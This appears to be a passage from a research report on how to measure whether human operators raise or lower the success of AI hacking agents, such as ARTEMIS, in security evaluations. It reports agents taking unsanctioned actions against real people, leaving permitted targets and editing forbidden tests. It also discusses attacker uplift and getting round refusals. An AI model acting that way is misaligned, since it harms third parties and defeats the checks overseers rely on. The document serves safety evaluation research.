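The ARTEMIS study tested professionals and the agent separately but didn't test professionals directing the agent, so it can't show whether direction helps or hurts. Professionals averaged 61 points alone, and the agent scored 95. If professionals directing ARTEMIS had averaged 75, direction would have lowered the agent's score by 20 points, even though the professionals did better than they had alone. If they had averaged 110, direction would have helped. RAND's uplift trial tested people using models but not the same models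 alone, so it can't show whether the people lowered the models' scores.

The individual findings suggest that human direction could have either helped or hurt ARTEMIS. It handled graphical interfaces poorly and missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found, so an operator could have directed it to that flaw. But both ARTEMIS configurations broke into an older server whose management page modern browsers refused to load. None of the professionals broke in, because they gave up when their browsers failed. A professional directing ARTEMIS might have told it to abandon that server too.

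Lin and colleagues also gave hints to the weaker configuration about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. The hints had five levels of detail, and each attempt could last up to two hours. The agent found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. They conclude that the agent had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them.

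This is weak evidence because the agent made only one attempt at each hint level. It found one flaw from the machine's name alone, and that was the one it missed with the most detailed hint. The hints also covered only earlier failures, as in Tang and colleagues' follow-up, so the test couldn't reveal any derailments.

The comparison between ARTEMIS and the professionals also calls for caution. Each ARTEMIS configuration ran once, and the lower-scoring one outscored only five of the ten professionals. The professional who beat both configurations had studied the network before the contest. According to an appendix, the team redesigned ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with that of one of the best participants on the same network. If the scored runs used the new design, the agent-alone result already included some human direction.

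### Copying a run at the moment of intervention

A trial that compares whole runs needs many of them, because runs differ for many reasons unrelated to the operator. Researchers can avoid much of this variation by forking a run. Just before an operator's instruction reaches the agent, they save the agent's conversation, its files and running programs, and the state of the machines it is attacking. They then start several copies from that point, giving the instruction to some and letting the rest continue without it.

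Suppose 14 of 20 untouched copies (70%) capture the flag, compared with 9 of 20 copies that received the instruction (45%). Since all 40 copies share the same history, the operator's habit of stepping into failing runs can't explain the 25-point difference.

Chance could still explain the difference, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 55 points to a gain of 5. Researchers would learn more about operators in general by forking many interventions a few times each than by forking one intervention 40 times. The average over many forks would show whether rescues outweigh derailments. Averaging would also avoid a problem in Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, which counted an agent as derailed even if it succeeded once and failed the next time by luck.

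In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) forked the runs of small models doing office work for a simulated online shop. They restored a run to the point just before a chosen action, then had the original agent continue five times after its own action and five times after a replacement proposed by another model.

These untouched copies are essential. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If they had compared the altered copies only with the original failures, they would have credited those chance successes to the model that intervened.

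In one part of the study, five models supervised 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The supervisors didn't know which were which, and each could replace one action per run. Their interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points and made almost no difference to the others.

This is evidence against the idea that stepping in usually does harm. Unlike Vasudev and colleagues' critic, these supervisors could supply the right action. But Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, and an agent that reliable may also recover easily from a bad interruption. The supervisors were also models rather than people, who might step in more often.

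Another example shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of action. An agent paying compensation for late deliveries had failed only because its final e-mail was wrong or missing. Models that knew the run had failed proposed corrections. Nine corrections rewrote the e-mail, and four or five of the five continuations from each succeeded, compared with one of five untouched copies. Another correction changed the refund made just before the e-mail from €2.66 to €12.26. All five of its continuations failed, while three of the five untouched copies succeeded.

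An expert who can tell from a log why a run failed may not have known during the run when to step in. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the failing runs by 45 points when it could study each complete run, but by only 31 points when it had to decide during the run. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

Researchers have used the same method with other kinds of agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that step. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) restores a physics simulation to an identical state before changing one thing. Nobody appears to have published a study that forks a hacking agent's run at the point where a person intervened.

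### Targets that can't be copied

Forking works only if the researchers can copy the target as well as the agent. On the university network, staff patched flaws as participants reported them, so an agent restored to its state from an earlier hour would have faced a network that had since changed. Copies attacking the same live machines could also use each other's progress, as one agent did in RAND's re-test. Lin and colleagues suggest building replicas of such networks for future studies.

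Restoring the agent's own computer is difficult too. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some common agent software restores files but not running programs, which can leave a program using data in memory from a file that no longer exists. Newer tools can save both and start several copies from one snapshot. But according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), these tools don't cover outside systems or lasting effects on them, such as an e-mail the agent has already sent.

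A fork can't copy the operator. He can continue with one copy of the run, but the others have to proceed without him, so the fork measures the effect of one instruction with no further direction. This exaggerates the harm if he would have noticed and corrected his mistake, and understates it if he would have made more. Simulated users like those of Kim and colleagues are a poor replacement, since they aren't designed to make the new requests that a new run might prompt.

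In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid copying by randomising interventions within each run. Whenever their customer-service agent proposed an action, the software randomly decided whether a stronger model would review it. This let them compare reviewed and unreviewed actions of the same kind across 2,280 runs. Review raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 nano for several kinds of action. For an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing actions that only looked up information had an average effect close to zero.

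Researchers could flip a coin each time an operator sent an instruction, and deliver it to the agent only on heads. This would work on a live target, and the operator could still react to what followed. But the operator might soon notice that the agent was ignoring about half of the instructions, and start to behave differently. Each flip would also show the outcome either with the instruction or without it, but not both, so the method would need many runs. For safety, the agent would always have to receive and obey an order to stop.

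Neither method measures all the harm an operator causes. If the agent waits ten minutes for an instruction before the researchers save its state, every copy has already lost those ten minutes. Only a comparison with full runs in which the agent works alone can measure that loss.

### Outcomes other than success

An operator can lower the success rate for good reasons. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* disclosed that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

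Suppose an agent captures 80 flags in 100 runs but goes outside its permitted targets in ten of the successful runs. An operator stops those ten and changes nothing else. The success rate falls from 80% to 70%, but the number of flags captured within the rules stays at 70. The drop is a loss for a criminal who doesn't care about the rules, but not for a company testing its own defences. A trial should therefore report both the total number of flags captured and the number captured within the rules.

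Direction can also lead an agent to break rules. In another experiment, Sawarni and colleagues gave a coding agent notes encouraging it to edit tests it was forbidden to change. The notes raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the effect of timing is uncertain.

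A score can also fail to reflect the work that false findings create. Two of the 11 flaws that the better ARTEMIS configuration reported were invalid, as were about 45% of those from the other configuration. Invalid reports earned no points but carried no penalty. An operator who only discarded them would have saved the university's staff some work without raising the agent's score.

The study also couldn't show whether an operator would have helped ARTEMIS avoid detection. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. To test this, a trial would need active defenders and a record of when they noticed each attack.

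### What a loss means for risk estimates

An attacker can always leave the agent alone, so an estimate of what he could achieve should start from the larger of *A* and *D*, even if every participant in the trial chose to intervene.

A trial that tests an agent only under human direction can miss that the model crosses a safety threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of the smallest effect of concern. Suppose people succeed in 10% of attempts alone and 40% when directing an agent, while the agent alone succeeds in 80%. Directing the agent increases success fourfold, which is below the threshold, but an attacker who lets the agent work alone gets an eightfold increase.

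Evaluators can use the agent-alone success rate without first proving that human direction lowers success. They can measure this rate without recruiting anyone, and it shows what the agent can do whether or not it differs statistically significantly from the directed rate. The directed condition is still useful because it may turn out to be the more dangerous one.

The higher of the two success rates, with and without human direction, may still underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because he could let the agent work alone and direct it only after it fails. If the agent alone succeeds in 60% of runs and he rescues a fifth of the failed runs, his success rate is 68%, even if directing every run from the start would give only 50%.

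Cost also matters. The better ARTEMIS configuration cost $59 an hour and a professional costs about $60 an hour, so an attacker who went unnoticed could run the agent twice for the price of one directed run. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of the two would succeed 84% of the time. An operator would be worth paying for only if they raised the success rate of a single run above 84%.

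If newcomers lower an agent's success in a trial, that also gives little assurance that attackers will, because participants may use the agent for an afternoon while attackers have months to learn when to leave it alone. Assuming that attackers will perform like newcomers could also skew estimates for future models. Since trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from how uplift changed with benchmark scores in past trials. If those trials included only people who held their agents back, the forecasts would be based on the assumption that future attackers will do the same.

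The agent-alone rate can overstate an attacker's chance of success if testers switch off safeguards that the attacker would face. A public model may refuse the task, or its developer may close the attacker's account. People may get round some refusals, as in the biology study, so human direction may raise the success rate with safeguards on even if it lowered the rate with them off. Evaluators therefore need to test the agent both alone and under human direction, with safeguards on and with them off.
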